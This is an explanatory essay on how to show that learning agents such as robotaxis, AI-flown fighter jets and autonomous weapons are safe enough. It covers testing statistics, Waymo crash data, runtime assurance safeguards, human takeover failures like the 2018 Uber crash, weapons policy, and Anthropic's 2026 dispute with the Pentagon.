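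Faster computers have weakened part of the argument. If 10,000 simulators each ran 100 times faster than real time, they would simulate three billion flight hours in 125 days. But those hours count only if the simulated flights resemble real ones, including combinations of weather, faults and pilots' reactions that nobody thought of. If the simulator gets a physical property wrong, like the mass of the rod that the robot knocked over, every simulated hour repeats the error.

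Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at what a clean record tells us about the future. If assessors start with no reason to favour one failure rate over another, and the system then runs for t hours without failing, its chance of running for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. For a 95% chance, the failure-free test has to last 19 times as long as the planned period of use. A fleet that will fly ten million hours in service would need 190 million hours of failure-free testing first.

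### What design analysis and earlier evidence add

Assessors usually know something about a system before testing it. Engineers can prove mathematically that a small program never issues a certain command, trace how each part could fail, and draw on years of experience with a similar design. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

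Bev Littlewood and John Rushby developed a way to combine testing with analysis, which *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains. Suppose a complex system does the work and a simple one can bring the machine to a safe state, so a dangerous failure happens only if both fail. Testing gives a limit p on how often the complex system fails. Analysis gives a probability q that the simple system contains any relevant fault. The chance of a dangerous failure is then at most

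p · q

For example, 30,000 clean trials support a p of 1 in 10,000. If assessors are 99% sure that the simple system has no fault, q is 0.01 and the product of p and q is one in a million. Testing alone would need three million clean trials to support that figure. Multiplying p by q is valid because a system with no faults can't fail on the same difficult case as its partner. It wouldn't be valid to multiply the failure rates of two programs that each fail occasionally, since both might fail on the same case.

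*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies how to make cautious claims when an expert has some remaining doubt. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses. The 99% is the weak point, because it is a judgment and not a measurement. In the worst case, the other 1% is the chance that the system fails every time, so the chance of failure on the next use could be just over 1%. A few successful tests would rule out a system that always fails, but not one that fails once in 1,000 uses.

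The method also requires a system simple enough to analyse. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that mathematical proofs are practical only if engineers design for them, and that reliability calculations need a small number of interacting parts. A neural network with billions of weights has too many. Assessors can't reasonably be 99% sure that a network will never miss a pedestrian, so analysis adds much less to their confidence in the part of the agent that learns.

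### When the conditions or the system change

The 3/n rule assumes that conditions in use will resemble those in the test. If a car drives three million miles in dry weather without a crash, the rule supports a rate of at most one crash per million miles in dry weather. For snow, n is zero, so the rule gives no limit. The problem is worse for an agent that explores, because it deliberately looks for situations it hasn't met.

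The rule also assumes that people use the same system they tested. Butler and Finelli note that if the failure rate changes over time, testers have to measure it again at each point, which takes even more testing. An agent that keeps learning may have a new failure rate after every update.

A fleet that drives four million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks covers 24 million miles with each version. Even if nobody dies, that record alone only supports the claim that the death rate is below 12.5 per 100 million miles, which is more than 11 times the human rate. To claim a lower rate, the developer has to show that results from earlier versions still apply.

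Some earlier test results usually remain valid after an update. If an update affects only how a car changes lanes, earlier tests of its brakes and airbags still count, and engineers can replay recorded traffic to check for new faults. The effects of retraining a neural network are harder to limit, because learning something new can damage what the network learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An update meant to improve driving in rain might make the car worse at noticing cyclists, so the earlier evidence about cyclists would no longer be reliable. If an agent changed its own weights every day, no version would build up a long record. An agent that stores what it learns in files has a similar problem, since one false note can change what it does.

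### The record of driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock had only calculations to work from, but driverless cars now provide evidence from real driving. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the car up to June 2026. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

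| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These figures include crashes that other drivers caused. The benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also counts the number of vehicles in crashes rather than the number of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the benchmark group.

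Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human benchmark would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The serious-injury result is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be as high as about 0.03 per million miles, but that would still be about 85% below the benchmark.

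The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published by Waymo's researchers in a peer-reviewed journal, describes their method and covers the first 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier peer-reviewed comparison by the company, at 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes. Since that earlier comparison, the estimate has changed little while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

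The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, provides an outside check. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes the institute's July 2026 study of about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. Smart Cities Dive reports that from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The result varied widely by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

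The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. This may explain part of the lower injury rate, but probably not most of it. Waymo counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Its airbags also deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's fleet has had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had on the same streets. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) stresses that such a result is valid only for suitable benchmarks, places and operating conditions. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven little so far, and its five service areas get no appreciable snow. The human average also includes people who are drunk,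 tired or looking at a phone. Waymo can't compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers in the same way, because nobody records how many miles such people drive. The results also don't apply to other companies' cars, many of which can't be assessed this way because their operators don't publish their mileage.

The record doesn't show whether the cars reduce deaths either. The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths and uses a national benchmark that includes freeways. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. A single unusual case could make a large difference. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A count that ignores fault would normally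 include his death.

The 271.3 million miles combine many versions of the software. Waymo points out that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting them up would leave too little data for each version. But a new version could be much worse and barely change the combined rate. If a fleet had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over 250 million miles, and a new version then had 1.2 over 20 million, the combined rate would rise only to 0.64. Waymo therefore relies on other tests to decide whether each new version is ready. Its record is evidence about cars that engineers update in controlled releases and that staff can advise remotely, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent that rewrites its own behaviour while driving.

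### Rules for systems that change

Regulators and standards bodies generally deal with learning by deciding who has to approve a change, and when.

| Rules | Main requirement | Treatment of later changes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, vehicles | Find and reduce hazards that arise without a breakdown | Monitor vehicles in use and repeat the analysis when needed |
| UL 4600, autonomous vehicles and similar products | Make a complete, evidence-based case for safety | Keep the case valid as the product or its surroundings change |
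| EASA proposals, aviation | Show that the AI and its training data are trustworthy | Freeze the learned model at approval and assess a retrained one as a change |
| FDA change plans, medical devices | Specify future changes and their tests in advance | Release changes that follow the plan without a new application |

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cases where a car acts dangerously even though nothing has broken, such as when its camera system mistakes a white lorry for the sky. Developers look for hazardous situations, including ones they didn't know about, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard doesn't authorise a car to retrain itself on the road.

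UL 4600 is built around a *safety case*, a structured argument that a product is safe enough, with evidence for each step. It addresses machine learning directly, and developers have to show that changes in learned behaviour after release don't undermine safety. They choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption. If one assumption is that the car detects 99.99% of pedestrians in time, for example, they have to keep checking this while the car is in use. UL 4600 leaves more room for learning than requiring a frozen design would, but a developer would still need to argue convincingly that versions that don't exist yet will be safe enough.

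The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more restrictive. Its guidance for AI that assists or works with people covers models that learn before approval and then stay fixed, but not models that learn during operation. In November 2025 it proposed detailed requirements for trustworthy AI that follow the same general approach. An airline could collect data from flights and the manufacturer could use it to train a better model, but the aircraft couldn't switch to that model by itself. This keeps the system in use the same as the one tested, but slows improvement.

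The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes furthest towards approving changes in advance. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, which Congress authorised in 2022, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For instance, the maker of software that detects strokes in brain scans could plan to retrain it for new scanners and release each version that reaches a stated accuracy. The FDA's guidance allows for changes that software makes automatically as well as those people make. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

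A plan that requires every new version to pass a test relies on that test, so the test must be stricter when there are many versions. Suppose the limit is one dangerous error per 100 cases, and a version passes if it makes no such error in 300 new cases. A version exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing. If the developer tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 600 cases per version without a dangerous error. An agent that updated itself every day would need even more cases per version, because it would produce more versions.

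## What limits an agent and who takes over when it fails

An agent can pass every approval test and still meet something the tests left out, so engineers also limit what it can do during use. They can add a simple safeguard or restrict the agent to conditions it has handled before, and they usually arrange for a person to step in as well.

### A simple safeguard around a complex controller

Runtime assurance lets a machine use a controller that nobody can fully verify, by pairing it with a simpler one that can take over. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain how the parts fit together. The primary controller, which may be a neural network or a person, does the job. The fallback does very little, such as levelling an aircraft's wings and pulling up, so engineers can prove or test thoroughly that it works. A monitor applies a switching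 rule many times a second:

1. The primary controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would take the machine, and whether the fallback could still keep it within a set limit from there.
3. If the fallback could, the machine carries out the action.
4. If not, the fallback takes control.
5. The primary controller gets control back once the machine is safe again. Some designs also require it to meet a further condition.

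Suppose an aircraft must stay above 1,000 feet and is descending at 100 feet per second. The safeguard takes one second to react, and the aircraft loses another 600 feet while it recovers. The fallback therefore has to act by

1,000 + (100 × 1) + 600 = 1,700 feet

At 1,700 feet the aircraft is still well above its limit, but if the monitor waited any longer, the aircraft would fall below that limit before it could recover. If the aircraft pulls up with the same force, the height it loses in recovery grows with the square of its descent rate. At 200 feet per second, it loses 2,400 feet in recovery, and the fallback has to act by 3,600 feet.

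This calculation doesn't depend on what the primary controller is or why it is descending. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to verify the safeguard again each time they change the primary controller. That is a big advantage for an agent that learns, because retraining can make earlier test results unreliable. Hobbs and colleagues add that people still need some confidence in the primary controller itself.

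Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report flight tests of a safeguard that takes over gradually. It mixes two commands:

command = (1 − λ) · (pilot's command) + λ · (fallback's command)

Far from any limit, λ is almost 0 and the pilot has full control. It rises to 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback can still keep the aircraft safe. In September 2024, the team tested this on the X-62A, an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses to test control software. A human pilot tried to fly through an altitude floor, an altitude ceiling and the boundary of a permitted area, but the aircraft never crossed any of them in 14 test scenarios. It did exceed its g-force limit by fractions of a g, because the safeguard used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands.

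The floor was at 18,700 feet, so a failure would have done no harm. Fourteen successes out of 14 are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. The safeguard stepped in further from the floor than necessary, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes existing designs as overly conservative and adds that they can in principle still allow a safety violation.

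### When the safeguard is wrong

The 1,700-foot rule depends on correct measurements, a correct model of the aircraft and a correct list of dangers. The table shows what happens if one of these is wrong and the fallback still acts when the altimeter reads 1,700 feet.

| What is wrong | Lowest height reached |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 feet |
| The altimeter reads 300 feet too high | 700 feet |
| The aircraft is heavier than the model assumes and loses 900 feet in recovery | 700 feet |
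| The descent rate is 150 feet per second, but the sensor reports 100 | 200 feet |
| The map leaves out a hill 1,200 feet high | The aircraft may hit the hill while still above its floor |

Engineers can add a margin for sensor errors if they know how large the errors can be, but not for a danger they haven't thought of. A monitor that checks only altitude will not react to another aircraft or an empty fuel tank. Runtime assurance is therefore good at stopping an unpredictable controller from causing a known kind of accident, but it gives much less protection in an environment whose dangers are unknown.

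An agent may also have no safe fallback. Hobbs and colleagues note that a car can stop in a safe place, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. But a car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going, and a surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through repairing an artery. In such cases, designers have to prevent the agent from starting an action unless it has a safe way to finish or abandon it.

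### Fighter jets with learned controllers

DARPA announced in *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) that AI agents had flown the X-62A against a human-piloted F-16 in the first such air combat tests. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during 21 test flights. The agents used machine learning, which the aerospace industry had long kept out of flight-critical systems because of the risk.

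Safety pilots aboard the aircraft could independently switch off the AI, but they never had to during the dogfights. In nose-to-nose encounters, the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed and they were flying straight at each other, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision. A pilot who waited for a clear sign of trouble at that distance would have had almost no time to act, so the tests must also have relied on the AI following the rules.

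According to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), officials would not say who won, but they said that the AI sometimes behaved in ways they did not expect and that gaps remained between simulation and real flight. The team could load new software while the jet was waiting to take off and switch between versions of an agent in the air. This speeds up development but leaves little time to test each version, so the aircraft depends more on safeguards that work with any version.

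*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines a planned flight test of a neural network, using a method for finding hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. An automatic safeguard called runtime assurance prevents collisions, and a safety pilot is the final backup. The plan keeps extra distance between the aircraft so that the pilot has room to recover if runtime assurance fails.

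In later Air Force tests, which Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026, an AI agent flew missile-evasion manoeuvres in the X-62A, Army Recognition reports. In April, an agent used a real infrared sensor to find and intercept a live T-38 jet, whereas earlier agents had relied on simulated target data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 successful intercepts over eight flights but doesn't give the number of attempts. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel test that month, which included improved safety rules to stop autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by users.

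In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. Three years after the first AI dogfights, a pilot still sits in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

### Keeping an agent to known conditions

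Civilian developers also restrict where a system operates, as a test range does. They define an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a system may work by itself. For a driverless car, these might include certain streets, a maximum speed and no snow. If the car can't continue within these conditions, it should stop safely or hand over control.

This removes much of the uncertainty about an unknown environment. But conditions can change during a journey, and the car has to detect this. For example, fog can come down when the car is already on a bridge with nowhere to pull over. Developers can also define the conditions correctly and still overlook what happens when a whole fleet meets the same difficulty at once.

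### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers had no electricity at one point and that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car would sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it had chosen the safest option. So many cars did this at once that requests piled up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

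City officials had serious problems apart from the robotaxis. Police had to direct traffic by hand, and the Department of Emergency Management advised residents to stay home. Waymo says the gridlock was mainly due to the scale of the power cut and the number of dark signals. The company paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves so they would not block emergency vehicles.

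Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. After the larger one, it began giving every car information about regional outages so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency plans and keep updating its training for first responders, which more than 25,000 had already taken. The company's account gives no figures for requests, waiting times or stuck cars, so outsiders can't tell from it how badly the system was overloaded.

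### Why rare requests arrive together

A small team can cope with a large fleet for months and then fail within an hour. As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours on average, and each request takes one minute to answer. The staff receive 100 requests an hour, so on average fewer than two people are busy. If the requests are independent, the chance that a team of ten has more than ten requests to handle at any given moment is about two in a million.

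A power cut makes many cars request help at once because the traffic lights are out. Suppose each moving car now sends one request an hour. The fleet's 1,000 cars send up to 1,000 requests an hour, but ten people, taking a minute per answer, can handle only 600. Cars stop while they wait and send no new requests, so the queue grows until about 400 cars are standing still. The other 600 then send requests as fast as the staff can answer them, and each stopped car waits about 40 minutes for an answer.

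The real situation can be worse because stopped cars can block others, as Stanford CIS describes robotaxis doing during the power cut. Staff may then have to move certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. The connection cars use to request help can fail at the same time. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights. In its own account, Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention the networks.

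Even if cars request help on a shrinking share of their steps, a fleet can get stranded when the requests all arrive in the same hour. Waymo's remedy makes sense because one message about the power cut can replace thousands of nearly identical requests. But it removes some human checks and works only for a problem Waymo has already seen.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads, cut power and disable phone networks at once. Before one happens, a company can simulate thousands of simultaneous requests for remote help and test whether its cars can get out of the way without it.

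### A person who only watches

A person inside the vehicle has no queue or phone network to deal with, but it is hard to stay ready to take over from a machine that nearly always works. "Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why, using industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automatic system and do whatever they couldn't automate. According to research that Bainbridge cites, even motivated people can't keep watching for a rare event for much more than half an hour. People also lose skills they don't practise, and they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is unusually hard.

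Better automation leaves people less prepared to take over when an agent fails. If an agent needs a person to take over once in 1,000 hours, somebody who watches it for 2,000 hours a year will do so about twice a year. That is too little practice to keep a difficult skill, and after long quiet periods the person comes to expect that nothing will happen.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each change disrupted its prediction of where she was going. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

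The software detected that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. But Uber had programmed it to wait for one second before responding to emergencies, to prevent needless braking from false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, so it relied on the operator behind the wheel to brake. The operator had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

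The car was travelling at roughly 44 miles per hour and was about 110 metres away when it first detected Herzberg. An alert driver needs about 55 metres to react and stop from that speed on a dry road. A driver might not have seen her in the dark as early as the sensors detected her, but the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

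The Board gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a failure to guard against the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, and its system made that person responsible for watching the road, so a single lapse could be fatal.

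The safety pilots in the X-62A flew short, planned tests in which they expected trouble, so they had a much better chance of staying alert than someone who sits in an ordinary car for hours. Their success is therefore weak evidence that the person in the car could do the same.

### When people are slower than the machine

People also fail when they are in full control, and an automatic system can sometimes save them. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Around the time of the third call, a runtime assurance system called Auto GCAS rolled the jet level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

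No remote operator could have been a dependable safeguard in this case. The instructor was an expert, was paying attention and saw the danger, but could only talk to the pilot, who was unconscious. The jet was losing about 900 feet per second, so each extra second of delay would have used up almost a third of its remaining height.

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75% of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths. The laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later count of 13.

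This is strong evidence for automatic takeover when the danger is well understood and there is no time to think. Requiring a person to approve the recovery would have made the 2016 flight more dangerous. Likewise, Waymo's cars have a low rate of injury crashes with nobody at the wheel, so good results don't always require a human driver who can take over.

People are more useful when there is time and nobody has prepared a response. In 2009, for example, pilots landed an airliner on the Hudson River in New York after birds disabled both engines. Auto GCAS could not have done this, because its only response to approaching the ground is to pull up. A system that must handle both kinds of emergency therefore needs an automatic fallback for the fast, familiar ones and a person with enough time, information and practice for the rest.

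### Human judgment over weapons

A human who takes over a weapon too late can't undo a death it has caused. The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which aims to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

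The directive requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban them or require a person to approve each shot. The appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon that then works alone. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) adds that the people who authorise or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

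The department also has to test each weapon in realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt and try to defeat it. If the weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask for further instructions. If learning changes how the weapon operates, it has to be tested again. These rules would make it hard to use a weapon that keeps learning in battle.

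Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some defensive systems, such as those that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles when people may be too slow to respond. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

Testing can't cover everything an enemy might do. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 version listed jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes of failure. A battlefield is an unknown environment where an enemy tries to mislead the agent, so good results on a test range are weaker evidence of reliability than they would be for a self-driving car.

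The requirements above come from the January 2023 version, which was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart for approvals and a working group, but no major new limits. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Just Security described the update as still pending in July and argued for tighter definitions, since people use "autonomous weapons" to mean different things.

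### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should set such limits. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and the company refused on the 26th. On 3 March, he formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

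Anthropic accepts that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical for national defence, but it objects that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them and that using them this way would put soldiers and civilians at risk. It says it offered to work with the Pentagon to make these systems more reliable. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it could not "in good conscience accede" to the demand for unrestricted use.

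The Pentagon argues that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools within the law. Thayer (2026) makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Commanders need to know that a system will work when they need it, and they can't be sure of this if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This is a serious concern if a restriction could disrupt an operation already under way, but a limit both sides agreed to in advance is easier to plan around.

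Both sides in Anthropic's court challenge to the US supply-risk label used the unpredictability of AI in their arguments. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at a hearing, and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. These are reasons for the Pentagon to be careful about depending on Claude, and also for not letting Claude or similar models from other companies select targets alone.

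The Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive, but it needs the supplier's consent to change a contract. However, Anthropic's contractual restriction covers only Anthropic's models. If the Pentagon buys a less reliable model from a company with no such restriction, the weapon could be more dangerous. Testing requirements that apply to every supplier avoid that problem, as long as the Pentagon enforces them.

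The courts have so far disagreed. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside a parallel designation, made under a different law, as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's statements. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the separate case, finding "ample support" for its view that Claude was a national-security risk. Neither case required the judges to decide whether an AI model is reliable enough to control a weapon.

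On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as still open in November.
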